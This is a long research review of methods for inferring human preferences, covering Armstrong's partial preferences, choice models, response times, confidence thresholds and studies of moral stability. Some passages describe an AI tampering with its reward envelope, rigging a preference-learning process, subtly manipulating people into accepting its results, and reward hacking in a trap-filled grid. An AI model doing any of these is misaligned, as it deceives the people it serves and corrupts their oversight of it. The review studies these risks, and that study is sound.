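That second agent used a counterfactual method, which Armstrong and colleagues explain using the example of an envelope. An AI whose goal is to maximise whatever reward someone writes in the envelope in the next hour can write one itself. It gains nothing by tampering with the envelope if its goal is instead to maximise what someone *would* have written had nobody switched the AI on.

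In the liposuction case, the AI would ask what the person would have come to think without the AI's influence. That removes its reason to praise the operation, but the answer still depends partly on chance, since an advertiser might have swayed the person first. A learner could instead average over many fair descriptions, though someone would have to decide which ones are fair. Armstrong and colleagues also expect almost any learning process that people can modify while it runs to be riggable, so the designers would need to settle a great deal in advance.

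### Brief questions and partial preferences

In 2019 Armstrong developed the scheme into a research agenda. He now tried to capture what a person prefers at or around one moment, instead of averaging their opinions over years to come.

Armstrong's basic unit is a *partial preference*, a comparison that someone makes within a mental model of a small part of the world. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he gives the example of preferring to see a film with a friend. The model contains the film, the person and the friend, and almost nothing else in the universe affects it. Looking for preferences in mental models rather than in behaviour is a way around the result he proved with Mindermann, but choosing to look there is itself a normative assumption.

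People have few such comparisons in mind at once, so the AI must estimate what they would think if something prompted them. *One-step hypotheticals* describes the prompts as short interventions, such as a question from a friend or an item on television. Each must be the first prompt the person receives in some period, perhaps a week, so that earlier ones haven't already changed their mind. The prompts can raise new issues, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. When a commenter asked whether such questions reveal preferences or create them, Armstrong said they do a bit of both. He expects people's answers to contradict each other at times but still contain a lot of information.

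*Simple and composite partial preferences* illustrates how much a judgment can depend on the model that comes to mind. Someone who thinks of a relic as having merely sentimental value may judge that it is never worth a human life, while someone who thinks of the millions who have worshipped it may judge that its survival is well worth ten lives.

Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, imagines asking a person to price a small violin. The hypothetical answers average about 5.5, but they vary with the time of day and with whether the description includes the accurate word "handmade". The AI could take the average, or it could use the person's meta-preferences to decide whether their morning or evening self represents them better. In practice it could ask only one or two questions before the person's attitude to the violin changed, which Armstrong thinks would taint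 any further answers. A commenter objected that people's opinions usually become more valid as they think longer, so the first answers may be the tainted ones. Brief questioning limits the AI's influence but gives the person little chance to reflect.

The agenda gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations, such as what to do if plants were conscious, because people form their concepts in ordinary life and those concepts may not fit other situations. In the interview, Armstrong imagines a race bred to want very strongly to be slaves, without enjoying it. Most people's ideas about slavery assume coercion, so they give little guidance here. *Star Trek*, by contrast, counts as familiar despite its technology, because its characters face decisions that today's viewers understand. Armstrong later studied this problem in its own right. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*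 (2022), he compares it to when physicists gave up the ether and had to carry their old results over into a new framework.

The discount on preferences about unfamiliar situations doesn't depend on the person's confidence. Armstrong notes that it can apply even when they are extremely sure of the preference. This is reasonable if the person is probably mistaken about what the situation would be like. If the AI is only unsure what they mean, it should average over the possible meanings instead.

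Meta-preferences can still raise or lower other weights, but each may refer only to preferences below it. The wish not to care about bacon is therefore always applied first, and bacon gets 0.3 instead of 0.55. The addict's wish can now reduce the craving to zero. But a higher preference doesn't automatically override a lower one. In Armstrong's example, a vague desire to meet some formal standard of behaviour need not overrule a strong love for a particular person.

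In a toy model of the adjustment, a robot sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. Its preference for the correct bin over the wrong one has a weight of 20 for cubes and 17 for eggs. It also has a meta-preference, with a weight of 1, for treating the two alike. This moves each weight one point towards the other, to 19 and 18. A meta-preference with a weight of 1.5 would have made them equal.

### Why simple addition fails

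Armstrong first planned to turn every partial preference into a set of scores and add them up, but he dropped this plan when he found it could produce the wrong ranking. To put his abstract example in terms of food, suppose someone makes five comparisons, each with a weight of 1. They prefer curry to both soup and salad, and they prefer soup to salad, toast and porridge. The winner of each comparison gains half a point and the loser loses half a point.

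| Meal | Simple addition | Armstrong's later method |
|---|---|---|
| Curry | 1 | 0.67 |
| Soup | 1 | 0 |
| Salad | −1 | −0.67 |
| Toast | −0.5 | −1 |
| Porridge | −0.5 | −1 |

Simple addition puts soup level with curry, although the person prefers curry. Soup ties because it appears in more comparisons with things the person likes less, and one more such comparison, with cold rice, would put it ahead. Simple addition also exaggerates gaps. Without the direct comparison between curry and salad, curry would be 1 point ahead of salad. Adding that comparison doubles the lead to 2, though it only confirms what the other comparisons implied.

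In the later method, the AI chooses scores so that the gap between two meals is as close as possible to the weight of the comparison between them, by minimising the squared errors. The person's three comparisons among curry, soup and salad each have a weight of 1. No scores can make all three gaps equal 1, so the AI chooses scores with gaps of 0.67, 0.67 and 1.33.

The AI also multiplies each squared error by the comparison's weight, so the weight sets both the size of the gap and how much an error matters. Armstrong grants that these could differ in other agents, but he thinks that when humans have a slight preference, they generally also don't care much about getting it right. But someone may think an evening class would be *far* better than staying in and be very unsure of it. The AI could instead use strength to set the size of the gap and confidence to set how much an error matters,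 so that firm comparisons count for more than doubtful ones when they conflict. This would be better than ignoring confidence, but it would be incomplete, because a doubtful comparison that conflicted with nothing would keep its full gap, and the learner would still need to work out its expected value.

The method has trouble when no comparison connects two groups of outcomes. Armstrong gives the groups the same average score because he has no better option. In the robot's case, this made an egg's presence on part of the conveyor belt count as a gain, when by common sense it should never have been a gain and should have been a growing loss as the egg moved towards the exit. One of the robot's own meta-preferences happened to remove these scores.

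In the toy model, the weight of each of the robot's preferences varies with the phrasing of the question, and the AI uses the average by default. It penalises the more variable preferences only if the robot has a meta-preference for doing so. Armstrong thus leaves it to each person to decide whether unstable preferences should count for less. That respects people who have a view, but most have probably never considered the question, so the designers' default applies to them.

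### Objections to the agenda

Wei Dai, commenting on the agenda, doubted that an AI could extend partial preferences to every possible situation. Dai values positive conscious experiences, for example, but can't tell whether an arbitrary physical system contains a mind that is having one, and didn't see how standard machine learning could determine this. Armstrong replied that this problem belongs to an earlier stage, in which the AI works out what a person's concepts refer to, and agreed that machine learning couldn't yet solve it. That leaves the problem unsolved, and no choice of weights will make up for a learner's failure to identify what a preference is about.

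Dai also thought that many people have terrible meta-preferences, which would be dangerous if there are moral truths they could miss. Armstrong answered that in such cases he would give preferences more weight than meta-preferences. *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* raises a similar worry, that people often propose principles for handling their preferences that would be disastrous in practice. It also compares the agenda to early image recognition, in which researchers designed many features by hand and later did better with large models and more computing power.

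In the interview, Armstrong responds to this comparison by saying that researchers can check whether a system has recognised an image, but have no correct utility function to check a synthesis against. More data would not show that they had oversimplified someone's values, so he wants to build in some protection by hand. This is a good answer, but it means nobody can easily check his own choices either. He hopes these choices won't matter much. If an even mixture of two moral theories isn't disastrous, he argues, a 45/55 mixture shouldn't be either, even though a powerful AI might produce very different worlds from the two mixtures.

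Another commenter accepted that some formal process was necessary but doubted that it should produce a utility function. Armstrong mainly argues that other kinds of preference tend to drift. Someone might swap chocolate mousse for cherry pie and cherry pie for maple pie, then stop on noticing that the next swap would take them back to the start. The dessert they ended up with would depend on the order of the offers. People who lose out this way will tend to make their preferences more consistent, so he would rather construct a good utility function now than let one arise by chance. His agenda also mentions an argument that incoherence does people little harm, which would weaken the pressure to become consistent.

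Fixing a utility function early also conflicts with many people's wish to keep changing morally. *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* describes a value whose weight will end up at 0 or 10, with equal probability. The AI sensibly uses the average, 5, and so disagrees with the person whichever weight they end up with. If the person wants to agree with the AI, it has a reason to steer them towards 5. Armstrong admits that he has only partly accounted for moral growth.

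Armstrong also worries that people will reject whatever an AI tells them they want, simply because it tells them. In 2018 he suggested that the AI could ignore this reaction if it would be equally strong whatever the result, and otherwise try to minimise it. By 2019 he was considering having the AI produce a first version and refine it with people. He added that if the result was known to be fairly safe, people might want the AI to manipulate them subtly towards accepting it. A commenter replied that anyone who discovered this would trust the AI less and rebel more. Letting people revise the result openly seems much better, but it also lets them modify the learning process as it runs, and Armstrong and colleagues expect an AI to be able to rig that kind of process.

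## Sure or merely keen: measuring confidence and strength from choices

Armstrong's scheme needs a number for how much someone likes bacon and another for how much they want to be slim. Most systems that learn from human feedback estimate such numbers from choices, assuming that people usually pick the better option but sometimes don't. The standard formula is the logistic, or Bradley–Terry, choice model:

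chance of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

Here β measures how consistently the person picks the better option. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) uses the common name for β, the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the better option.

Suppose Nadia picks a drama over a comedy on 73% of the evenings when both are available. Many combinations of how much more she values the drama and how consistently she chooses what she values fit that record equally well.

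| Difference in value | Consistency (β) | Product | Chance of choosing the drama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 73% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 73% |

She might like dramas much more and choose carelessly, or like them slightly more and choose carefully. Watching her for another ten years would make the 73% more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, concludes that choices identify only the product of consistency and the scale of the values, so claims about the right β are meaningless until someone fixes the scale.

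*The Missing Coefficients* (2026) sets the scale by convention, making each person's weights add up to 1. Suppose Nadia's choices imply that weight times consistency is 3 for a good story and 1 for jokes. Her weights are then 0.75 and 0.25, and her consistency is 4. These weights are enough to choose programmes for her, because rescaling every value leaves the best programme unchanged. But we can't tell from them whether she cares more about television than her brother does, because his weights also add up to 1.

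Money gives a less arbitrary scale. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) includes payments in the choice model, along with a separate β for each person. Suppose one unit of value is worth £1 and the learner offers Nadia £1 to watch the comedy. If she values the drama 2 units more than the comedy and her β is 0.5, she will still choose the drama 62% of the time. If she values it 0.5 units more and her β is 2, she will choose it 27% of the time. Ridge thought bets like these would reveal a person's confidence. The method assumes that the offer doesn't make her choose more carefully, and that £1 matters equally to everyone whose values the learner compares.

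Even a correct β doesn't measure Nadia's confidence. Someone very unsure which of two options is better can still pick the same one every time because it seems slightly more likely to be better, and a person with no doubts can press the wrong button. The difference in value doesn't isolate strength either. A learner given the correct βs for Nadia and her brother would still record the evening class as a 3 for both, although only her brother had doubts about it.

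Using β to represent confidence can even move a weight in the wrong direction. If Nadia picks the drama 73% of the time, a learner that assumes β = 1 infers a difference of 1. If it lowers β to 0.5 because she seems unsure, it infers a difference of 2 from the same record, so her doubt doubles the inferred strength of her preference. A lower β is useful for making untrustworthy choices count for less as evidence, as *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes for choices that probably reflect a bias. But how much a choice should count as evidence is separate from how much the preference should count once the learner knows it.

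### Close calls and hidden differences

So far we have assumed that β is the same for all of one person's choices. If it is, the learner can at least compare the strengths of that person's preferences. A preference Nadia acts on 88% of the time then involves twice the difference in value of one she acts on 73% of the time. Xing (2026) argues in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that β varies between choices, because some differences are harder to notice than others.

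Raters who spend thirty seconds comparing two chatbot answers about a medicine may split evenly even if one answer contains a dangerous error that takes ten minutes to find. They may also split evenly over two equally good answers. Xing calls the first comparison "hard because hidden" and the second "hard because close", and the standard model treats both as near-ties. Raters can also have a default, such as a liking for long answers, that shifts their choices regardless of quality. Xing proves that if defaults can vary freely between pairs, *any* set of values fits the choices exactly. If there are no defaults but attention varies, any values that rank the options correctly will fit, so the choices give no information about strength.

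Varying attention can also make a learner that uses the standard model rank answers in the wrong order. In an example of Xing's, answers A, B and C are really worth 2, 1 and 0. Suppose raters choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, because C's flaw is obvious next to B. Raters choose the better answer more often in every pair. But if the learner sees each pair equally often and sets C at 0, the best-fitting values are about 0.98 for A and 1.1 for B. The learner ranks B above A because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. Armstrong's later method for fitting scores to comparisons would make the same mistake if it took its weights from these percentages.

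More ratings help establish which of two answers is better only if people pay some attention to the difference between them. By Xing's lower bound, halving that attention roughly quadruples the number of ratings needed. For example, a learner might need at least 81 ratings to keep the risk of error to 5% at one level of attention, and at least 324 at half that level.

Xing looked for signs of this in votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two AI models. Removing ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. About 4.2% of the variation in the results was circular, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, which no set of values can reproduce. Chance alone would produce 2.5% on average. The excess was largest for coding questions, where checking an answer takes the most effort. This fits the theory, but the votes came from many people asking different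 questions, and pooling them can also create circular results.

The list of options can also distort inferred strengths. Pitis describes a choice among eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The logistic model, extended to many options, predicts that the odd one out will be chosen 9% of the time. A person who sees just two real alternatives might choose it half the time. With β at 1, a learner would conclude that it was better than each paraphrase by 2.3, more than the largest difference in Nadia's table, although the person has no preference.

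### Looking for strength outside the choice

In chatbot training, raters often see each pair of answers only once, so there is no percentage to work from. A learner that fitted a single choice as closely as possible would make the difference in value between the two answers infinite. In practice, neural networks give similar answers similar values, which keeps the differences finite and conveys some information about strength. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) tried to learn more about strength from other signals, beginning with how long people take to choose.

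Kaufmann and colleagues assume that people decide faster when they have a strong preference. If a rater takes 1.2 seconds over one comparison and 2.3 seconds over another, the first preference is probably stronger. A different rater may take five seconds over everything, so the method ranks comparisons by speed only within a group, such as those made by one person. It then trains the learner to give the chosen answer a higher value, with a larger gap for comparisons ranked as faster. This doesn't require knowing how many seconds correspond to how much value.

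In simulations where response times really did depend on strength, this matched the accuracy of the standard model with 61–83% of the data. Results with real people were mixed. Kaufmann and colleagues used a dataset called MultiPref, in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers, with four ratings for each comparison. They tried three signals and tested the results on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark:

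- Agreement among the four raters improved the score by 3.0 percentage points over the standard model.
- The raters' own statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" improved it by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.
- Response time did poorly, perhaps because the recorded times included other questions the raters had to answer.

They also tried random rankings as a control. These beat the standard model on new comparisons from MultiPref but not on RewardBench 2, so part of the improvement on MultiPref came from the training procedure rather than information about strength.

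Agreement among raters, the signal that worked best, is also the furthest from any one person's strength of preference. It measures how widely people share a preference. Four raters may all slightly prefer the answer without a typing error, while a two–two split may hide passionate views on each side. Agreement is useful for a chatbot that serves everyone, but it is a poor measure of how much Nadia cares.

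The other signals mix strength with confidence. A rater might call a preference "clear" because one answer is much better or because the rater is sure it is better. The speed of a choice is ambiguous in the same way. Nadia would choose a warm bath in a second, since she has no doubt that it is mildly pleasant, but she might think for a week about whether to write her novel. A learner that treated speed as a measure of strength would conclude that the bath mattered more to her than the novel.

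### Stated confidence and disagreement

Asking people may be the simplest way to learn how sure they are. In *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to compare pairs of research proposals and say how confident they were in each choice. The system started from a model of what researchers in general prefer, learned each researcher's taste from 15 comparisons, and then predicted 10 more.

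Fan and colleagues used the confidence ratings to score these predictions, not to train the system. They converted each rating to a probability p and weighted the comparison by 2 × |p − 0.5|, so a choice made with 50% confidence has no weight, one made with 75% confidence has half weight, and one made with certainty has full weight. Their system scored 0.693 out of 1, and the best rival scored 0.642. The general model scored 0.680 before learning anything about the individuals, so with only 70 test comparisons there is little evidence that learning about them helped.

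The study treats confidence as a measure of how strong a preference is, but the two can differ greatly. Suppose a researcher is 95% sure that one proposal is better than another by 1, and 60% sure that a third is better than a fourth by 10. In each case, if she is wrong, the other proposal is better by the same amount. The study's formula gives these choices weights of 0.9 and 0.2. The expected loss from backing the proposal she thinks is worse is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.9 in the first case and 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 in the second. The second mistake would lose more than twice as much in expectation, yet it counts for less than a quarter as much in the score. Multiplying each weight by the size of the difference would correct this, so the right formula here is strength times confidence, whereas the study uses only confidence.

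Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, discounts for two kinds of disagreement instead. The learner keeps several estimates of how valuable each action is, and several annotators also rate the action. It then scores the action as

average value ÷ (1 + k₁ × disagreement among the estimates + k₂ × disagreement among the annotators)

where k₁ and k₂ set the size of the discounts. Singha tested this on a simulated agent that crosses a grid towards a goal and can collect misleading rewards from traps on the way. In the largest grid, trap visits over the last 100 attempts fell from about 4,290 with a standard method to 274, a drop of 93.6%. Average reward fell too, from about 166 to 1.2. Singha puts this down to the agent's avoiding the traps, but the goal was worth 10, so such a low average leaves it unclear how often the agent got there.

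Disagreement among the estimates reflects the learner's own uncertainty. Averaging the estimates already accounts for that uncertainty, so a further discount would normally count it twice. There is still some reason to apply a further discount here, because an agent that searches for the action with the highest estimate will tend to find one it has overrated.

Disagreement among annotators is harder to interpret. Singha's three annotators were simulated and gave noisy readings of one reward, so discounting their disagreement makes some sense. Real annotators may simply want different things. Suppose three people, all sure of their ratings, give one option 5, 5 and 5 and another 10, 10 and 4. With k₂ at 0.5 and no disagreement among the estimates, the second option's average of 8 shrinks to 2.9 and it loses to the first option's 5, even though two people would gain a lot from the second option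 and the third would lose only a little.

The formula also makes harmful options look better when people disagree about them. If the ratings are −10, −10 and −4, the average of −8 shrinks to −2.9, so the option looks safer than one that everybody rates −5. The multiplication rule has the same fault when applied to warnings, because it makes a doubtful danger look like a small one. Yudkowsky's proposal that doubt should weaken "don't do that" more slowly than "do this" would reduce the problem.

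### More confidence for higher stakes

All these methods give a preference less weight when the person is less confident in it. *Confidence in preferences* (Hill, 2012) instead uses confidence to determine which preferences a person may rely on for a given decision. The more important the decision, the more confident she must be in those preferences. If she isn't confident enough, she should defer the decision, for example to a later date or to someone else. Hill gives the example of a young academic who might try out new material on a friendly audience but present material she is surer of when potential employers are there.

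In Hill's model, a person has many possible rankings of her options, ordered from most to least plausible in her view. For a minor decision she consults only the most plausible. As the stakes rise she consults more of them, and how quickly she does so depends on how cautious she is. She may choose an option only if it is at least as good as every other option in all the rankings she consults.

Suppose Nadia's most plausible ranking puts writing her novel first, walking second and decorating her flat third. A slightly less plausible ranking puts walking first, writing second and decorating third. For a month's leave, she consults only the first ranking and chooses writing. For a year's leave, she consults both, finds that no option comes first in both, and puts off the choice. Both rankings put decorating last, so an assistant could rule it out. A more common rule in economics allows any option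 that comes first in at least one ranking, so she could choose writing or walking but not decorating.

We can compare Hill's approach with multiplication by using the earlier numbers for Nadia's leave. She is 70% confident that a month's writing would be worth 10 and thinks it would otherwise be worth nothing, while she is certain that a month's walking would be worth 6. A year of either would be worth twelve times as much. Hill only ranks levels of confidence, but suppose for simplicity that a decision about a month requires 60% confidence and a decision about a year requires 90%.

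| Leave | Writing (strength × confidence) | Walking | Multiplication | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 7 | 6 | Write | Write |
| One year | 84 | 72 | Write | Defer |

Multiplication gives the same answer both times because raising the stakes multiplies both sides by twelve. Hill's answer for the year seems more sensible, but an expected-value calculation can explain much of its appeal once we add details missing from the table.

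Higher stakes often make a mistake disproportionately bad. Suppose a wasted year, unlike a wasted month, would make Nadia miserable, and that her misery would be as bad as a successful year of writing would be good. This would add 120 to her loss if she was wrong about writing. Compared with walking, she would gain 48 if right and lose 192 if wrong, so she would need to be more than 80% confident, whereas for the month she needed only 60%. The required confidence rises with the stakes, as Hill says it should, but the learner can calculate it instead of choosing it.

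Higher stakes also make information more valuable. Talking to her novelist friend was worth up to 0.75 to Nadia before a month's leave, so it would be worth up to 9 before a year's leave. If arranging the talk means a loss of 2 for her, she should start writing at once if she has a month, but talk to her friend first if she has a year.

Hill's remaining claim is that it can be right to defer even when there is nothing to learn. A judge in England may rule on a very difficult case and also declare it fit for appeal, without expecting a higher court to do any better. Expected value gives no reason for this. But when an assistant defers to Nadia, she gets to decide how to spend her own year, and she may care about that even if the assistant would have chosen the same thing. Hill's threshold therefore seems more useful as a rule for when an assistant must ask than as a way of setting weights.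 It is also more practical because it doesn't require preference strengths, which are hard to recover from choices.

But an assistant that ignores strength and has a confidence threshold of 90% would defer at 89%, however much Nadia stood to gain. If the offer of a year's leave expires tonight and she can't be reached, deferring means turning it down. Hill suggests that someone who can't defer should choose the option they are most confident in, but the assistant would still have to decide whether letting the offer lapse counts as deferring. Yudkowsky's preference for inaction raised the same difficulty with the television's factory setting.

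Hill also suggests using confidence to combine the preferences of different people. Each person orders all the possible rankings by how implausible they find them, and the group adopts the ranking with the lowest total implausibility. Suppose Ann leans towards A but finds both a tie and B only one step less plausible. Bob is surer of B, and finds a tie one step less plausible and A two steps. The total implausibility is 2 for A, 2 for a tie and 1 for B, so the group ranks B first. This is reasonable if Bob is sure because he knows more, but if he is just more opinionated, the rule rewards him for it and gives Ann a reason to exaggerate.

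Hill also warns that it is a category mistake to treat confidence in one's preferences as uncertainty about them. Hill argues that when Nadia is deciding, there is no hidden fact about what she prefers for her to be ignorant of, as there is about tomorrow's share prices. Her lack of confidence is a feature of the preference itself. This is a good reason not to merge her confidence with the assistant's uncertainty, since the assistant can be ignorant of what she prefers. It is less convincing as an account of all her doubts, since some may be about whether the novel would be any good rather than about what she prefers.

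### Doubts that no fact can settle

Armstrong draws a related distinction between uncertainty, which more knowledge can remove, and what he calls *fuzziness*, which it can't. He imagines someone who has never thought about population ethics, the study of how to value futures with different numbers of people. An AI runs a hundred reasonable simulations in which it introduces them to the subject in slightly different ways. In 45 they come to favour the greatest total happiness, in 15 the greatest average happiness, and in 40 a compromise. The AI now knows everything about the opinions this person might form, but it still has to decide what to count as their view, and more knowledge won't settle that.

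Armstrong lists several ways to decide. The AI could round the result to the most common view, combine the views with weights of 45, 15 and 40, give them equal weights, or use a rule that gives extra protection to whichever view is doing worst. These methods can select different policies. Suppose one policy scores 10 by total happiness, 0 by average happiness and 2 by the compromise view, while another scores 6 by all three. Rounding to total happiness selects the first policy. The 45–15–40 mixture selects the second, which scores 6 against 5.3 for the first.

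The AI would calculate the same mixture if it thought there was a 45% chance that the person already held the total view. The two cases differ when the AI can investigate. If it is merely uncertain, it should look for the answer, as the sandwich drone does. Treating the drone's problem as fuzzy would be like delivering half a sandwich to each address. If the preference is fuzzy, there is no answer to find, and another simulation only adds one more result to the hundred. The person's meta-preferences may help the AI choose between the methods, but Armstrong expects meta-preferences to be ambiguous in similar ways.

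Fuzziness could also explain Nadia's 73%. The logistic model treats her choices on the other 27% of evenings as mistakes, and if they are, the assistant would serve her best by always playing the drama. But she may have two settled moods and prefer the comedy in one of them, in which case the assistant could look for signs of her mood and play what suits it. If her preference is fuzzy, either programme would have seemed right to her on many evenings, depending on which she saw advertised first. Her comedy choices on those evenings would then be neither mistakes nor the result of a mood the assistant could detect.

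## The same moral question asked again: testing stability

If Nadia's assistant can't tell whether her comedy nights are mistakes or reflect her mood, it could ask her the same question again on another day. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) did this in *Moral Change or Noise?* with the question of which of two patients should get the only available kidney.

### Two patients and one kidney

Eight facts described each imaginary patient: child dependents, years of life they would gain, years on the waiting list, hours they could work afterwards, chance of rejecting the kidney, weight, past drinking, and convictions for violent crime. Participants made 60 choices in each session, and the sessions were about two days apart. Of the 1,410 people who took part, Keswani and colleagues analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. Of these, 132 completed all five sessions,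 over about eight days.

Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the facts and the patients reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them. In the two easiest pairs, seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. In the two hardest, four facts favoured each. In one of these, the first patient had waited nine years instead of seven, could work longer hours, had a healthier weight and had no convictions instead of two. The second had four dependents instead of two, would gain 15 years of life instead of 10, had not been a drinker and was slightly less likely to reject the kidney.

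Keswani and colleagues counted how often people departed from their own more common answer to each repeated pair. On average, people did so 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

These rates indicate more inconsistency than they seem to. Someone who tossed a coin every time would depart from their usual answer only about 34–38% of the time, not 50%, because whichever patient they chose more often would count as their usual answer. If someone departs from their usual answer at random 20% of the time, any two of their answers will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2).

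### Changed answers without a changed mind

People can change their answers without changing their views. The logistic model implies that they will do this occasionally, and more often on close calls.

Keswani and colleagues found more changed answers when a person's other choices implied that the two patients were nearly equal, when the person took more facts into account and, less clearly, when they took longer to decide. They conclude that the changes are not just random noise. The slow answers are evidence against carelessness. But close choices are the ones where noise can change an answer, and people also take longer over them, so this pattern doesn't show that anyone's view changed.

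Their other measure reflects people's underlying views more directly. They fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, then had the models predict 10,000 new choices and measured how far they agreed beyond chance. If two models agree on 85% of choices and chance alone would give 50%, the score is (0.85 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.7. Models fitted to only 60 answers will disagree somewhat even if the person hasn't changed, but this error should not grow with the time between sessions. The disagreement did grow, with a correlation of −0.12 between the time gap and agreement, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one. Some people's views, or their ways of answering, therefore seem to have drifted within days, but the average drift was small.

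To look for the causes, Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median on both measures.

| Repeated answers | Fitted models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Steady | 147 | They relied more and more on the fact that mattered most to them |
| Steady | Shifting | 49 | The same, but they began by using more facts |
| Changing | Steady | 55 | Little changed, and they kept using many facts |
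| Changing | Shifting | 153 | They changed how much importance they gave to different facts |

The 55 people with changing answers and steady models look most like people with a settled view who find many of the choices close. The other groups are harder to interpret. People who came to rely on one fact may have worked out what mattered to them, or may have been tired and taken a shortcut. The 153 may have judged each pair separately, answered carelessly, or still been forming a view. They decided faster than the 55, which is consistent with carelessness but doesn't prove it.

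A learner should rely on the later answers if people were working out their views, on the earlier ones if they were getting tired, and on all of them if the changes were noise. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, even when researchers collect them over many days, and that a learner also needs people's reasons. Each pair appeared twice in every session, which allows one further check. A slow change of view should produce more changed answers between sessions than within them, whereas momentary noise should produce about as many of each.

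The instability also made people harder to predict. Neural networks, each trained on one person's answers, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 less stable participants than for the 147 more stable ones. This is partly inevitable, because no model can predict people's answers more reliably than they repeat them. But in three tests out of four, the error rate for the less stable group also rose as participants answered more questions after the training, which noise alone would not explain. A learner that asks such people only once will therefore predict their answers less accurately over time.

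None of this justifies multiplying a preference's strength by how often the person repeats it. In the logistic model with β at 1, choosing the same patient 95% of the time implies a difference in value of 2.9, compared with 1.4 at 80%. The changed answers have already more than halved the inferred strength, so multiplying 1.4 by 0.8 would count them again.

### Asking people to think first

The kidney study measured stability over time. Some participants may have thought about kidneys between sessions, but nobody gave them new information or asked them to reconsider. To measure stability under reflection, researchers must prompt people to reflect, then check whether their answers change. Two studies have prompted people to reflect or to correct a learner, but both aimed to improve predictions.

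Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, used the language model GPT-3.5 to interview people about their values. In one experiment, 21 participants watched a simulated farm worker collect apples and rubbish in a small grid of orchards, some of which belonged to others. They said whether the worker behaved respectfully, and why. The model then suggested which features they seemed to be relying on and offered others they might consider. If this changed their view, they could revise their judgements once. The model also asked about the example it was least sure of. In the other experiment, nine participants went through the same process with dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare.

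Participants then judged 50 new cases, and Blair and colleagues tested how well the language model could predict their judgements from the interview.

| Method | Respectful behaviour (21 people) | Self-driving car (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Interview with reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Same method without the reflective dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Small network trained on one person's 30 judgements | 59% | 79% |
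| Small network trained on everyone's judgements | 48% | 77% |

The reflective dialogue added 9 and 12 points. The second gain is very uncertain because it comes from only nine people, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 27 points. The ordinary networks did better on the car dilemmas, but they needed 30 examples from each person, whereas the interview used six.

These gains don't show that reflection changed what people wanted. Only seven of the 21 participants and one of the nine went back to revise their judgements, and Blair and colleagues report that the method helped even when people's opinions were fixed. Much of the benefit may have come from better communication. People's replies to the suggestions gave the language model more information about their standards, and the version without the dialogue didn't have those replies.

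Several participants said in interviews that the examples or suggestions had changed what they meant by respect. As with Armstrong's brief prompts, the dialogue may have revealed a preference or created one. Participants judged the test cases only after the dialogue, so their answers can't show which happened. Nobody asked them again a week later, either. The study therefore measures how well a learner can predict people's judgements after reflection, but not how many of their earlier judgements stayed the same or how long the new ones lasted.

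Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, let people correct what a learner had inferred about them. In one experiment, 450 people each chose between actions in 20 moral dilemmas, and in another, 449 people each made 20 choices between films. The learner represented each option with thousands of numbers, too many to interpret from 20 choices. Language models therefore generated ten named dimensions for each experiment, such as moral integrity and privacy for the dilemmas, or suspense and humour for the films.

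Some participants only made choices. The others also saw three inferences after each choice, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". Some of them could keep or remove each inference, and others could move it along a five-step scale. Wojtowicz and colleagues then tested how well the learner could predict each choice from the person's other choices. Among people who only made choices, using the named dimensions instead of ten random ones raised accuracy by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. For the other groups, they compared the learner with and without the corrections.

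| Type of correction | Gain on dilemmas | Gain on films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove each inference | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Move it along a five-step scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The −0.7 is too small to distinguish from zero. Yet the people in that group preferred the profile that included their corrections and rated its predictions as more accurate. People can therefore approve of a description of themselves that doesn't help predict what they will choose.

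Such people aren't necessarily mistaken. Someone may wish she loved serious films but keep picking comedies. Her correction then expresses a meta-preference, and shouldn't be judged by how well it predicts her choices. For the dilemmas, the learner predicted best when it gave the corrections less weight than it had given them during the experiment. This result about prediction doesn't settle how much the corrections should count when an assistant decides what to do for her. The sessions typically took 10 to 14 minutes and nobody repeated them, so this study doesn't measure stability over time or under reflection.

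An experiment could measure both by asking everyone twice and prompting only half of them to reflect in between. Suppose 100 people in each half choose the first patient. A week later, 85 of those not prompted to reflect choose her again, compared with 60 of those who talked the case through. A learner with data only from the people who reflected would estimate the preference's stability under reflection at 0.6. But 15 of the 40 changes would probably have happened without reflection, so a fairer estimate is 60 ÷ 85, or about 0.7. Asking everyone again a month later would show whether the changes lasted.

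### Content with what they know

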